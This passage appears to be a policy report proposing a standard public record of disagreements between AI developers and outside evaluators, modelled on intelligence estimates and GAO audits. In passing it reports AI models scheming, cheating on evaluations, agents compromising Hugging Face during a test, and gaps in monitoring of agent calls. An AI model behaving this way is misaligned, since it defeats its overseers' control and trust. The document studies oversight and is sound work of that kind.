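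The standards also distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, while confidence is how good the basis for that judgment is. If analysts give both, they must put them in separate sentences. METR does something similar in its graded reviews, where it rates its agreement with a claim separately from the quality of the developer's evidence.

The distinction has proved hard to apply. According to a National Intelligence University paper with information up to April 2019, the 2007 standards did not define confidence levels, so agencies used different criteria and seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Senior officials who read the reports were also confused. The paper gives an invented example of a judgment that makes no sense, in which analysts say a country will "almost certainly" invade tomorrow but have low confidence in this. Analysts with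 poor evidence should not be nearly certain.

### What readers understand by "very low"

Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimates, had noticed decades earlier that people attach different probabilities to the same words. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he discusses an estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

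Later research has also found that people differ widely in how they read a probability phrase, though each person tends to read it consistently, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Official scales differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several, and "very likely" means at least 90% on the UN climate panel's scale but at least 80% on the one used in US intelligence.

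A paper on language models, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), combines earlier studies of how people interpret such phrases:

| Phrase | Average reading | Range in US intelligence reports |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 85% | 80–95% |
| Low chance | 28% | Not on the scale |
| Unlikely | 20% | 20–45% |
| Very low chance | 14% | Not on the scale |
| Very unlikely | 12% | 5–20% |

These figures suggest caution about phrases like "very low risk", which both Anthropic and METR have used about catastrophes. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* says that people tend to overestimate low probabilities expressed in words. But a 14% chance of catastrophe would be appalling, and presumably neither Anthropic nor METR meant anything close to it. Readers probably don't take it that way either, because context affects how people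 interpret such phrases. The averages for "low chance" and "very low chance" also rest on only 27 responses each.

The same wording can hide a disagreement between a developer and an evaluator. Both might call a probability "very low" when the developer means one in 100,000 and the evaluator means one in 100, which is a thousand times higher. They could also appear to disagree because they used different words for the same number.

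Adding numerical ranges to probability terms helps readers understand them as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested four ways of presenting the US intelligence terms with 924 people. Readers came closest to the intended meaning when the range followed the phrase in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* cites a similar experiment with 1,202 people and NATO's scale, in which ranges worked better than words alone, whether or not the words appeared beside them.

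AI developers could not use the intelligence scale unchanged, because its lowest term covers 1% to 5%, and most of the important disagreements about catastrophic risk are probably about chances below 1%. Evaluators may be reluctant to put a number on something so uncertain, but even a wide range such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 100" would be more informative than "very low".

### How the Government Accountability Office answers objections

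The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO writes the report, and any disagreement usually comes from the agency it audited. GAO sends the agency a draft and typically allows 7 to 30 days for comments. The agency can point out errors and state whether it agrees with each recommendation, but it can't stop GAO from publishing its conclusions.

GAO normally reproduces the agency's letter in an appendix. In the main text, it summarises the agency's comments and explains whether they changed GAO's view. It usually also states whether the agency agreed in a one-page summary at the front, so readers can learn of a dispute without reading the full report.

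GAO then lists each recommendation on its website, even if the agency rejects it, and marks it as open, closed as implemented, or closed as not implemented. By law, the agency must also tell Congress within 180 days what it has done about the recommendations.

The Transportation Security Administration had officers watch airport passengers for behaviour that might reveal bad intentions. In a November 2013 report, the US Government Accountability Office recommended limiting the programme's funding until the agency had scientific evidence that such behaviour could identify threats. The report cited reviews covering more than 400 studies, which had found that people detect deception about as well as chance, or slightly better.

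The agency's parent department, Homeland Security, rejected the recommendation and disputed GAO's use of the research. GAO published the objections, answered them and kept the recommendation. It also suggested that Congress consider the lack of evidence when deciding on future funding. In 2017, GAO examined the agency's revised list of 36 behavioural signs and found no valid evidence for 28 of them. By then the dispute was much more specific, because both sides could go through the evidence for each sign.

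The estimate, the white paper and a typical GAO report treat dissent very differently:

| | 2002 estimate | 2002 white paper | GAO report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the dissent? | Mostly near the claim or at the end of the summary | In a few words beside the claim, if anywhere | In the main text, with the full letter in an appendix |
| Does it have a named owner? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does anyone answer it? | Not in the key judgments | No | Yes, the auditors do |
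| Does it survive into the short version? | Mostly | Mostly not | Usually, as a note on whether the agency agreed |
| Does anyone follow it up? | Not systematically | No | Yes, through the list of recommendations |

The estimate's best feature is that it put Energy's objection right next to the claim about the tubes, where a hurried reader could hardly miss it. GAO's readers have to turn to another section for the argument. But GAO is much better at answering objections and following them up. Its auditors have to explain why a criticism did not persuade them, while the majority in the key judgments only restated its view about the drone and did not answer the Air Force's point about size.

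OpenAI's list for gpt-oss also gave reasons for rejecting outside recommendations, but OpenAI, the party under review, wrote both the summary of the criticism and the reply. METR's reviews are closer to GAO's reports, except that METR did not promise to tell readers if Anthropic never made the corrections METR expected. A public list of open issues would solve that problem with little effort.

GAO's procedure also has limits, since GAO can't force an agency to accept a recommendation and decides for itself when to close one. But GAO has a legal right to agencies' records, which doesn't depend on staying on good terms with them. Agencies also know that Congress controls their budgets and may ask about an open recommendation. An AI developer can leave an evaluator's recommendation open indefinitely unless a regulator, a customer or the press takes an interest.

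## A minimum record of disagreement, and how policymakers could read it

AI developers and evaluators have no equivalent of GAO's public list of open recommendations. Between them, their documents do most of the other things a GAO report does, but no single document does them all:

| Case | Who writes? | Who can block it? | What can they remove? | Is dissent graded? | Is there a printed reply? | Does anyone follow up? |
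|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paragraph on METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anything | No | Yes, inside the summary | Not in the card |
| OpenAI's list for gpt-oss | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's account | Anything | By urgency | For three rejected items | METR, eleven weeks later |
| Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 | Apollo, in Anthropic's card | Anthropic | Not stated | No | Yes | Apollo retested the model, but the card omits the result |
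| METR's reviews of March and May 2026 | METR | Anthropic | Sensitive information | Yes, by type and severity | Not separately | Partly, in updated reviews |
| METR's two posts of November 2026 | METR | METR mentions only redaction | Any non-public information | METR judges risk and threshold separately | Anthropic answered elsewhere | A UK committee has asked for the evidence |
| FDA file on an approved drug | FDA staff | Nobody | Trade secrets and similar | No | Yes, with how the FDA resolved the dispute | Not routinely |
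| Departure of a company's auditor | The company, plus a letter from the auditor | Nobody | Nothing in the letter | No | The letter is the reply | The next auditor, in effect |
| GAO report | GAO | Nobody | Not GAO's conclusions | By recommendation | Yes, usually in full | Yes, on a public list |

A short standard record, published with every system card and risk report, could fill most of the gaps in the AI rows. Developers should include the record even when the two sides agree, because an evaluator can publicly contradict an entry that reads "no disagreement" more easily than a missing one.

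### What an embedded assessment would publish

Most of the parts for such a record already exist in published proposals, above all in the paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside a developer's offices with much the same access as its own risk staff. The paper distinguishes four levels of public disclosure. Applied to the invented case of the ten hacking tasks, they would look like this:

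| Level | What the public would learn |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing |
| A statement that the review took place | Who tested the model, why and when |
| A summary report | The evaluator saw the model solve six tasks and puts it above the threshold; the test lasted two weeks |
| A detailed report | Also how many attempts the model had, examples from the logs, and why the developer probably missed four solutions |

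Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. They note that California's SB 53 sets the same default schedule for developers to report assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, so officials could compare the two accounts. But quarterly reports are too slow for release decisions. Anthropic, for example, published the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and the one for Claude Mythos 5.2 in early November. A minimum record would have to come out with each card, and the detailed report could follow.

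The evaluator would keep editorial control, and the developer would have a narrow right to redact. The paper compares this right to the limits proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, who would let a developer remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. "Commercially sensitive" is a broad category, and Anthropic described the evidence it withheld from METR's November assessment in almost the same words, so Amodei's limits might have allowed most of those redactions. The requirement that evaluators flag material redactions would probably help readers more than the list of categories.

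A short record should reveal few of a developer's secrets, because it consists mostly of positions, dates and version names. METR was able to publish as much in November, even though Anthropic had a broad right to redact. If a description would give too much away, the entry could state only that a material redaction exists and which official body has seen the evidence. The larger risk of leaks comes from the evaluator's access, which exists whether or not anyone publishes a record. Company-managed devices and limits on offsite copies would reduce that risk. Lawsuits are a harder problem, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use the list of objections against the developer.

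Charnock and colleagues want the developer to respond publicly to the evaluator's report by stating which recommendations it will adopt and when, explaining why it rejects the others, and publishing regular updates. The evaluator could also publish unresolved disagreements alongside its findings. Serious concerns would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety and then, if necessary, to the board or another oversight body. As a later step, the evaluator could send a government body a largely unredacted report.

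METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring shows why this could matter. METR found a bug that left some calls between AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix it. The agreement for the November assessment could likewise have named a government body to receive the full version. Instead, the MP Byrne had to ask for it afterwards.

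The paper leaves open what should trigger escalation. One workable rule would be to escalate any dispute that the evaluator calls critical and the developer has not answered by a set date.

The paper acknowledges that all this could make companies less willing to take part. One compromise it discusses is an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but still makes the purpose and dates of the review public. That is much better than the silent exit in METR's pilot, because journalists and legislators could ask why a review ended without a report. The clause is hard to reconcile with the paper's call for guarantees that developers cannot block findings, so it is best understood as a fallback for companies that would otherwise refuse.

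Some companies seem willing to accept more. Amodei and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, have committed to giving evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support. But general support is easy to give before there is a contract to sign, and the companies with the most to hide will presumably sign last. Voluntary records would therefore work best as a template for laws such as the one in Illinois.

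### Where the proposals differ

Evaluators disagree about whether evaluations should mainly produce a verdict or evidence. Apollo's focus on testing developers' claims suits a record that begins with the claim, while Cotra puts new evidence first. Charnock and colleagues take a middle position, preferring detailed evidence but also suggesting that summary reports could use a standard rating system to make developers easier to compare.

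A minimum record is closer to Apollo's approach, and Cotra could reasonably object that it encourages people to read verdicts and skip the evidence. The best answer is to link each entry to the relevant pages of evidence. If the developer's claim is too vague to test, the evaluator should say so in the entry instead of inventing a more precise claim to disagree with.

The proposals also apply to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Charnock and colleagues list them among the internal documents that evaluators should be able to read and check against other evidence. An evaluator might find that the developer's tests used weak attacks or missed part of the monitoring system. METR already does something close to this in its claim-by-claim reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

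A safety case makes it easier to see how much a dispute matters. Suppose the developer in the invented case argues that its model is below the hacking threshold because the tasks were realistic, the model had enough attempts, and its score was low. The conclusion depends on all three claims, so an evaluator who rejects the second has undermined the whole argument. If the developer had offered three independent arguments for the same conclusion, losing one might change little. That is roughly why METR could doubt Anthropic's alignment tests in March 2026 and still accept Anthropic's overall conclusion.

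Small doubts can also add up. If an evaluator is 90% confident in each of three necessary steps, and the steps are independent, it should be only about 73% confident that all three hold. METR's grading can miss this because minor issues never lower a claim's grade, however many there are. A record should therefore let the evaluator grade the combined effect of its objections on the conclusion.

In June 2025, METR published its views on what companies should share about risks. In July 2026, it outlined the questions that an outside investigation of a misalignment incident should answer, the access this might require and how to share the findings. METR has made more specific requests in its reviews, such as asking Anthropic in May to run larger surveys and report evidence that could give earlier warning of AI progress. If a developer and an evaluator agreed on such evidence in advance, they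 would have fewer disputes later about which evidence counts.

### The eight fields

No published proposal contains the whole record below. The last column shows which parts come from a source and which are a synthesis of the cases.

| Field | What it contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The developer's exact claim, and any threshold it concerns | METR's reviews, which assess claims one by one |
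| Positions | One or two sentences from each side, in its own words | Synthesis; Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements but do not specify whose words to use |
| Type and severity | Whether the dispute is about facts, method, support, conclusion or what to do, and how serious it is | Severity from METR; the five types are a synthesis |
| Version and access | Which model or document the evaluator saw, for how long, and what it could not see | Access and limits from Charnock and colleagues; version identifiers from Bucknall and colleagues |
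| Material redactions | Whether any exist, and which conclusions depend on them | Charnock and colleagues, and METR's practice in November |
| Reply | Whether the developer accepts the criticism, and why or why not | Charnock and colleagues |
| Effect on the decision | What the developer changed, delayed or decided to do anyway | Synthesis, close to the EU Code's rule for reports to the regulator |
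| Status | Open, resolved or withdrawn, with a date | Progress updates from Charnock and colleagues; the labels are a synthesis based on GAO's list |

The evaluator should write its own position, and the developer should write its own reply. Neither should be able to edit the other's text except to remove secrets. This would have prevented the confusion in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, where OpenAI put its explanation for the cheating inside its summary of METR's findings.

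A formal entry can make a minor disagreement look serious. Severity grades help, but only if readers can trust whoever assigns them. An evaluator may exaggerate to get attention, and a developer has an obvious reason to play things down. The simplest approach would be to let both sides grade the dispute. If the evaluator calls it critical and the developer calls it minor, that difference is useful to a regulator. Disputes that both sides call minor could go in an appendix, as long as the evaluator has also considered their combined effect.

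### Two disputes in the record

Neither of the clearest recent disputes would fill every field. The table uses only what the two sides have made public:

| Field | METR's November review of Anthropic | Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI had sped up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | The released model behaves "roughly in line with other deployed models" |
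| Evaluator's position | It is "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" | "We advise against deploying this model either internally or externally" |
| Type and severity | Conclusion. The main verdict has no severity grade, but METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low | What to do. No grade, though advice against release is about as serious as a recommendation gets |
| Version and access | Models as of 15 July; the private risk report and extensive internal data; no hands-on access to unreleased models | An early snapshot. **Blank:** its date |
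| Material redactions | Yes, with descriptions of those that mattered | **Blank** |
| Reply | Later statements about AI's acceleration. **Blank:** a direct answer about the July models | Mostly agreed, and described fixes. **Blank:** an answer on internal deployment |
| Effect on the decision | **Blank** | Anthropic changed the model's training. **Blank:** whether the advice affected the release or internal use |
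| Status | **Blank** for the July models; Anthropic later announced that it had met a threshold on the basis of expected progress | Apollo found much less scheming in the released model. **Blank:** no update in the card |

Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models. The lack of hands-on access doesn't invalidate the review, because a question about the speed of research depends more on internal data than on trying a model. But a reader who saw only "high access" might assume that METR had tested everything.

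The row on decisions has the most important blanks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote on 6 November that Anthropic had said in its filing to sell shares earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's review came out only days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, so the review might have influenced Anthropic's change in position, but Anthropic gave other reasons. A policymaker can't tell from this sequence whether outside evaluation changes what companies do.

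The reply is just as hard to piece together. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa recounts. His post and the letter that White later sent to Parliament both suggest broad agreement, but neither is a clear answer to METR's point about the July models. A reader should not have to combine a social media post, a securities filing and a letter to an MP to learn whether a company accepts a criticism.

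The evaluator may also be wrong. METR misreported Anthropic's staff survey in March 2026 and corrected the mistake in May. Printing the developer's reply next to the criticism lets readers consider that possibility from the start. A dated status lets the evaluator withdraw an objection while keeping it on the record. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 needed this kind of update.

Giving the evaluator more time could eliminate some errors before publication. When METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to two extra visits so the investigators could clear up questions about earlier versions of their report. This extended the work from two days to six, according to Charnock and colleagues. The investigators still could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often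 unreliable. Those limits belong in the field on access, next to the findings they affect.

### What a policymaker needs on the first page

METR's president, Chris Painter, described the Hugging Face incident to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he said that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face.

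The senators also heard forecasts, including one from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, that developers could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Well-informed people can disagree about that forecast without either side having made a mistake, whereas Painter's figures are estimates of what had already happened, which OpenAI could in principle check against its logs. The forecast and the estimates may both be right, but policymakers should treat them differently, which is difficult in a spoken hearing.

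The subcommittee's chairman said Altman had declined to appear, so the senators could not ask him whether OpenAI accepted Painter's account. The hearing page, Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026), links to the witnesses' written testimony. A committee could ask an absent company for a one-page reply and post it there too. Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that legislators don't know how common incidents are because many may never become public. A record can't help with an undisclosed incident, but requiring one for every external evaluation would at least show how many evaluations take place.

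Legislators may read only news summaries, which necessarily leave things out, and never reach the testimony or the review. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens its summary with Anthropic developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That is a fair headline for METR's assessment, but it omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the wide range of plausible values. An equally accurate summary of the review METR published the same day could have led with METR's agreement that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. A reader who saw only one of these summaries would form a very different impression depending on which it was.

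The first page should therefore state whether a threshold or release decision depends on the dispute, and what evidence would settle it. For METR's review, it could read:

> Anthropic and METR agree that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 was low. METR thinks these models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2, but said in its private report that the true figure might be higher. To settle this, the two sides would need to agree on how to measure the speedup and let a third party see the redacted data. As of 5 December, the question remains open for the July models. Anthropic has since announced that, based on what it expects from future models, it met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

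This takes less than a minute to read. It also keeps a policymaker from treating the November announcement as an admission about July.

The sentence about evidence is the hardest to write. Cotra summarises two conditions in Anthropic's policy for dramatic acceleration. Progress must be at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to reach that rate. The change must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Both conditions leave room for dispute. METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, when AI may already have been contributing much to research. An earlier period would make the current acceleration look larger if progress was slower then, or smaller if it included a faster stretch. The two sides might not agree on the right baseline even if they both had every redacted page.

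By contrast, a quick rerun of Apollo's tests could have settled the dispute over Claude Opus 4. If a quick test would settle a dispute about a release, a regulator can reasonably ask the developer to run it before the release. If nothing will settle the dispute soon, the regulator has to decide how much risk to accept while waiting for more evidence. It can at least ask to see the redacted evidence in confidence.

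### Developers that choose mild evaluators

The record would be least useful if developers hired only evaluators who rarely object. Almost every entry would read "no disagreement", and a busy official might find that reassuring. This worry is realistic, because some bond raters lowered their standards to win business.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and either rotate between assessments or wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. They also warn against excluding everyone with past ties to AI companies, since so few people have the necessary expertise. Rotation also loses some expertise, because new evaluators must learn the developer's systems from scratch.

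Two disclosures borrowed from auditing would improve the record. A developer could state which other evaluators it approached in the past year and whether it asked them what they were likely to conclude. When it stops working with an evaluator, it could also explain why and publish a short letter from the evaluator agreeing or disagreeing with the explanation.

Once enough records exist, outsiders could also count how often each evaluator objects, how serious its objections are and how many turn out to be correct. An evaluator with a low count might have clients that are careful or that fix problems before publication. It would be more suspicious if an evaluator never objected to models in which others kept finding serious faults. To allow that comparison, developers would sometimes have to give two evaluators access to the same version of a model, and each evaluator should write down its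 conclusions before seeing the other's.
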